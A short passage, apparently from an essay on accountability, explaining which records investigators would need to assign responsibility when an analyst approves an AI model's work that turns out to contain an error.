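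Investigators also need records to assign responsibility after an error. Besides the saved exchange with the assistant, they would need to know how long the analyst had to review its work and whether the analyst tried to refuse approval. A log showing only who approved the work and when would point them to the analyst even if someone or something else caused the error.
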